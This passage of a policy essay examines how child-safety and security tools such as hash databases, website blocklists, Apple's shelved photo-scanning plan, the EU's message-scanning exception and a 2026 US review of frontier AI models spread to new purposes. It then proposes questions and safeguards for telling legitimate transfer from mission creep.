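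Douek wanted companies to keep cooperating, but with independent oversight from the start, before a crisis had fixed the design. Cooperation had helped the man in Poland who ran the text-sharing site JustPaste.it by himself. ISIS supporters had adopted the site, and he could not read Arabic well enough to moderate their posts. He might have had to remove everything in Arabic, but joining GIFCT let him remove only the propaganda.

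### What became of her warnings

Nearly seven years later, her warnings have a mixed record:

| Area | What Douek saw coming in 2020 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | A broader database with more members | Happened, as GIFCT widened its rules |
| Influence campaigns | Regular cooperation between companies and government | Grew at first, then shrank in the United States, where the FBI's task force closed in 2025 |
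| Deepfakes | A shared database like GIFCT's | Happened for intimate images, through StopNCII, but not for political fakes |
| Hate speech | More uniform rules across companies | Largely did not happen; Meta loosened its rules in January 2025 |
| Independent oversight | Still missing | Still mostly missing |

Hash matching spread to terrorist footage and intimate images, where many people repost the same file. Influence campaigns and hate speech depend more on who is speaking and why, which a hash cannot record. American politics also turned against cooperation between platforms and officials, which many Republicans regarded as censorship. Mission creep is therefore a tendency that technical limits and political opposition can stop. Her warning about oversight has held up best.

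### Blocking lists in Britain and Russia

In 2004 the British internet provider BT began using a filter called Cleanfeed to block web addresses on the IWF's list of child abuse sites. On 28 July 2011 a High Court judge, Richard Arnold, ruled that BT must use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a members-only site that helped people find pirated films. In October he gave BT 14 days to comply.

The court needed no new law for this ruling, because Section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act had since 2003 allowed it to issue orders against a provider that knew someone was using its service to infringe copyright. BT could comply cheaply because it already had a system for filtering child abuse material, and it put the initial cost at about £5,000. The film studios would have found it harder to argue that the order was proportionate if BT had needed to build a filter from scratch.

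Rights holders soon won orders against other sites, including The Pirate Bay in 2012. In 2014 the owner of Cartier won an order against sites selling counterfeit goods. Trademark law had no equivalent of section 97A, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant injunctions. In ten years, blocking had spread from child abuse material to copyright infringement and counterfeit goods. Parliament had not voted to use the filter for either of the new purposes, though a judge had heard arguments and published reasons each time.

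Russia's parliament did vote to create a national blacklist of websites, in the name of protecting children. Russian Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest while the bill was before parliament. President Vladimir Putin signed it into law on 28 July 2012, exactly a year after the Newzbin2 ruling. From that November, officials could list pages that contained CSAM, promoted drugs or encouraged suicide, and providers had to block them without a court order.

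In December 2013 a second law let the prosecutor general have sites blocked, again without a court order, for calling for riots, extremism or unauthorised protests. On 13 March 2014, three days before the referendum on Russia's annexation of Crimea, the authorities blocked three opposition news sites and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's blog. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that blocking the three sites had violated freedom of expression. By then, blocking was routine. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the authorities also blocked Facebook, Instagram and many foreign news sites.

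It is hard to say how much the child-protection law contributed, because a government willing to silence its opponents might well have built a blacklist anyway. But the first law had already forced providers to install filters and check a state list, so the second only had to add new reasons for blocking.

### Apple's plan to check photographs on phones

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photographs for known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The process had four steps:

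1. Apple would take only hashes that appeared on the lists of at least two child safety organisations in different countries. It would put them on every phone in a form that the owner could not read.
2. The phone would compute a hash for each photograph on its way to iCloud and attach an encrypted result. Neither the phone nor Apple could yet tell whether it was a match.
3. If an account reached about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt those results and see small copies of the pictures.
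4. An Apple employee would look at them and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

The threshold gave good protection against chance errors. In Apple's tests, 3 out of 100 million innocent photographs matched, but Apple assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photographs would have 0.1 false matches on average, so reaching the threshold of 30 by chance would be almost impossible.

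Most critics worried about who would control the list. The phone cannot identify the picture behind a hash, so a government could demand that Apple add pictures of protest banners or banned leaflets. Apple promised to refuse, and the two-country rule would have made it harder for one government to secretly add a picture. But a company's promise is weak protection in a country whose law can compel the company to break it. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had also extracted the hashing software and produced two unrelated images with the same hash.

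Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that wanted Apple to revive it, an Apple executive wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

Child safety groups say that decision has done harm. Apple sent NCMEC 267 reports in 2023, while Google sent about 1.5 million. In December 2024, people whose childhood abuse appears in images stored on iCloud sued Apple for abandoning the system. Nobody can know whether governments would have made the demands that critics feared. The harm from leaving known images in place is easier to document, though nobody knows how many reports scanning iCloud would have produced.

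### Europe's dispute over private messages

The EU has argued since 2020 about whether companies may scan private messages for child abuse. That December, its privacy rules for electronic communications began to cover webmail and messaging services, which removed the legal basis for scanning without users' consent. In 2021 legislators passed a temporary exception that allowed scanning but did not require it, and they extended it in 2024.

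Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2026/1881* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU law, gives most of the later steps. Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission’s proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation* adds Parliament's first vote.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension with limits |
| 26 March | Parliament rejected the extension after talks with governments had failed |
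| 3 April | The exception lapsed |
| 9 July | Parliament approved a new version with amendments |
| 23 July | Governments gave final approval |
| 31 July | Scanning became lawful again, until 3 April 2028 |

The talks failed because Parliament insisted on changing the scope of the exception while governments wanted to extend it unchanged, according to Agence Europe (2026).

Child-protection groups saw the lapse as a failure to protect victims. Thorn reported that more than 240 organisations condemned it, and argued that companies had the tools and the will to use them but lacked a clear legal basis. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) noted that reports concerning the EU had fallen by about 58% after December 2020. The IWF stresses that such a fall means companies detect less abuse and police have fewer chances to find victims, not that less abuse is happening. Europol,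 the EU's police agency, expected investigations to slow sharply. It had processed 1.1 million files from NCMEC in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

Privacy advocates object that scanning treats every user as a suspect. Even the preamble to the new regulation states that voluntary scanning interferes with all users' right to privacy. Mistakes can give company staff and police access to intimate pictures, including those teenagers took of themselves. Advocates also fear, with some evidence, that the method will spread to other crimes. In 2023 the news site Balkan Insight published minutes of a meeting in which Europol suggested to the Commission that detection could be useful in other areas of crime. The advocates would rather have police investigate suspects and companies remove public material faster.

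Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned that the lapse would cause a drastic fall in reports of child abuse. But Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, on the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that the BKA still received more than 10,000 a month from NCMEC. The number fell slightly, but it often fluctuates, and the BKA could find no concrete link between the fall and the lapse.

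The main reason is probably that several large companies kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would continue, relying on other EU law or their own terms of service. In December 2020, by contrast, Facebook had switched off its scanning of messages in the EU. The German figures support the conclusion that reports need not collapse if large companies keep scanning without the exception, which is narrower than Meister's conclusion that the exception is unnecessary. The figures cover one country for less than three months, and they cannot show whether smaller companies without large legal departments stopped scanning. The gap also had a drawback for privacy advocates, because the exception's safeguards lapsed while the scanning continued.

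Meister also found that only slightly more than half of NCMEC's reports to the BKA were relevant under criminal law. At 500 reports a day, somewhat fewer than 250 a day were not. The critics' term for these, "false reports", is too broad, because some probably concern pictures that are illegal in the United States but lawful in Germany, and many come from public posts rather than private messages.

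### What the EU restored, and what it left unsettled

Parliament used the lapse to narrow the scheme. The new version excludes services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message. MLex's *Platforms set to regain EU legal basis for voluntary child abuse detection* (2026) attributes the exclusion to Parliament's amendments, and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt services.

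The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) also excludes audio. It permits scanning for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting child sexual abuse and removing the material. A person must confirm the suspicion before a company reports a previously unidentified picture or a suspected attempt to groom a child. Companies must publish their false positive rates every year and handle complaints, and national data protection authorities supervise them.

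A permanent law has been under discussion since May 2022. The Commission's original proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. A company can scan encrypted messages only by checking them on the user's device before encrypting them, much as Apple had planned to do with photographs. The proposal would also have created an EU Centre to support the system, according to a Council of the EU paper. Governments disagreed for more than three years before settling in November 2025 on a version without compulsory scanning orders. Negotiations with Parliament began the next month and were still continuing when the temporary rules returned. The IWF has since launched a petition for the permanent law.

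When an existing power came up for renewal, legislators renewed only part of it, which a theory of mission creep would not usually predict. The child-protection groups consider this a loss because offenders also use encrypted services.

### An American order that disclaimed licensing

The clearest AI case of mission creep began with cyberattacks, which hardly anyone defends. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of the most advanced models. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that developers may give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order said 90 days. A classified process determines which models qualify.

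The order calls this framework voluntary and bars officials from turning it into compulsory licensing. Just Security observed that the president could not have created a licensing system this way in any case, because the order cites no law that would authorise one. The order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government can share information about software vulnerabilities.

On 12 June, before officials had implemented the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models and restored them on 1 July. The company said it had worked with officials on testing and been assured that the model was safe. The Cato Institute (2026) found that the government had justified the controls with verbal evidence and that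 nobody had reported an expert-led evaluation.

PYMNTS reported that the administration then pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners that officials had approved. In July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve companies' releases.

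The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In September an ethics watchdog sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). In an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), Conner treated the arrangement as licensing in practice but could not establish which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether developers could still share models with other governments.

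The administration can argue that it had to act fast. A model that is good at finding software flaws could do serious damage in a few weeks, and officials may have had evidence they could not publish. But Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blamed the improvisation on officials who had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts they now needed.

Blocking expanded to new kinds of content in Britain and Russia. The American power stayed close to its original subject but grew stronger. For at least two companies, a voluntary test became a condition of selling a product. Anyone designing a pilot case has to guard against both kinds of growth.

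### Telling transfer from creep

The same event can be both a successful transfer and mission creep. A film studio could describe the Newzbin2 order as an efficient reuse of a tool that already worked, while a free speech group could cite it as proof that a filter for child abuse material will end up blocking other things. Both would have the facts right, so a useful test has to be based on how the extension came about.

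Four questions help identify mission creep. Did someone with the authority to approve the new use specifically do so, after open debate? Is the new target defined as clearly as the first one? Does anyone know how often the tool will be wrong about the new target, and whom those errors will harm? Can an outsider inspect the decisions and get them reversed?

| Question | Blocking Newzbin2, 2011 | Export controls on Anthropic, 2026 |
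|---|---|---|
| Fresh authorisation | Partly: a judge approved it in open court under an existing copyright law | No: officials used export law days after an order that disclaimed licensing |
| Equally clear definition | Nearly: an earlier trial had found that the original Newzbin site infringed copyright | No: the criteria are secret |
| Known error costs | Partly: the court knew the cost to BT and that most of the site's content was infringing | No: the government published no evaluation and no estimate of the cost to users |
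| Outside oversight | Yes: published reasons and a right of appeal | Hardly: outsiders have had to sue for basic records |

On these answers, Newzbin2 was mostly a transfer. Its weakest point is that the order also covered new addresses whose main purpose was to give access to the site. The studios could notify BT of more addresses without returning to court, so outside oversight weakened as the list grew. The export controls were creep on every question. They may still have been the right decision, because the test covers only how a power spread, not whether a particular model was dangerous.

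The Russian blacklist shows why authorisation alone is not enough. Parliament passed a separate law for political content, so the extension would pass the first question and fail the other three. "Extremism" is much vaguer than CSAM, officials had little reason to count mistakes, and people could not rely on Russian courts to reverse a politically important decision. Outside oversight probably deserves the most weight, because an independent inspector can also find vague definitions and uncounted errors.

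A strict version of the test would prevent emergency action, since legislators cannot hold a debate while an attack is under way. They could instead allow a temporary extension that ends unless officials publish their reasons and win approval within a few weeks. The controls on Anthropic lasted 19 days, so they would have ended before a one-month deadline, but a duty to explain the decision afterwards would still have applied.

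### Which safeguards hold

Statutory purpose limits work best where legislators are independent and courts enforce the law. Under the EU's "sole purpose" clause, a company cannot lawfully rely on the exception to scan messages for terrorist propaganda or pirated films. Legislators can still change the clause, but only in public. Russia's blacklist also began with a limited purpose, but the Russian parliament widened it after 17 months. BT's filter had no statutory purpose limit because BT had built it voluntarily.

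Expiry dates gave the European Parliament the bargaining power it used to exclude encrypted services. If the exception had been permanent, governments could have ignored the demand. Besides the gap in 2026, expiry dates have other weaknesses. By April 2028, the EU will have relied on rules meant to be temporary for most of seven years. The Commission's report on how the new rules are working is due at the end of January 2028, 18 months after they took effect. Legislators will then have about nine weeks before the rules expire, so they will probably have to decide on another renewal without making much use of the evidence.

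Keeping a separate database for each harm makes an extension visible, because someone has to create a new list and decide who runs it. StopNCII's list of intimate images is separate from the IWF's list of child abuse images, so a dispute about an adult's consent does not affect the status of a child abuse hash. Apple's plan to require that two organisations in different countries supply each hash would have added a check within a single list. But separate lists do not limit the software, which will search for whatever hashes it receives.

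Auditors can find mistakes that the public cannot see, if they have access to the material and are free to criticise the scope of the work as well as its accuracy. Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, examined both when he audited the IWF on human rights grounds. The IWF's remit then included some obscene images of adults, and his 2014 report recommended that it deal only with child sexual abuse material. An audit of error rates alone would not have raised the question of scope. The EU's new reports on false positives will help, but the companies compile them themselves.

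People can appeal only if they know that something has happened to them. After the Cartier case, visitors to sites blocked by British court orders had to be told who had obtained the order and that they could ask the court to change it. When companies remove a user's content or suspend an account, the EU regulation requires them to explain the user's right to complain. That duty does not cover a user whom the company only reports to the police. This is understandable, since a warning could help an offender destroy evidence, but it means that an innocent person may never learn of the report. In those cases, regular outside audits have to catch the mistakes that an appeal would otherwise reveal.
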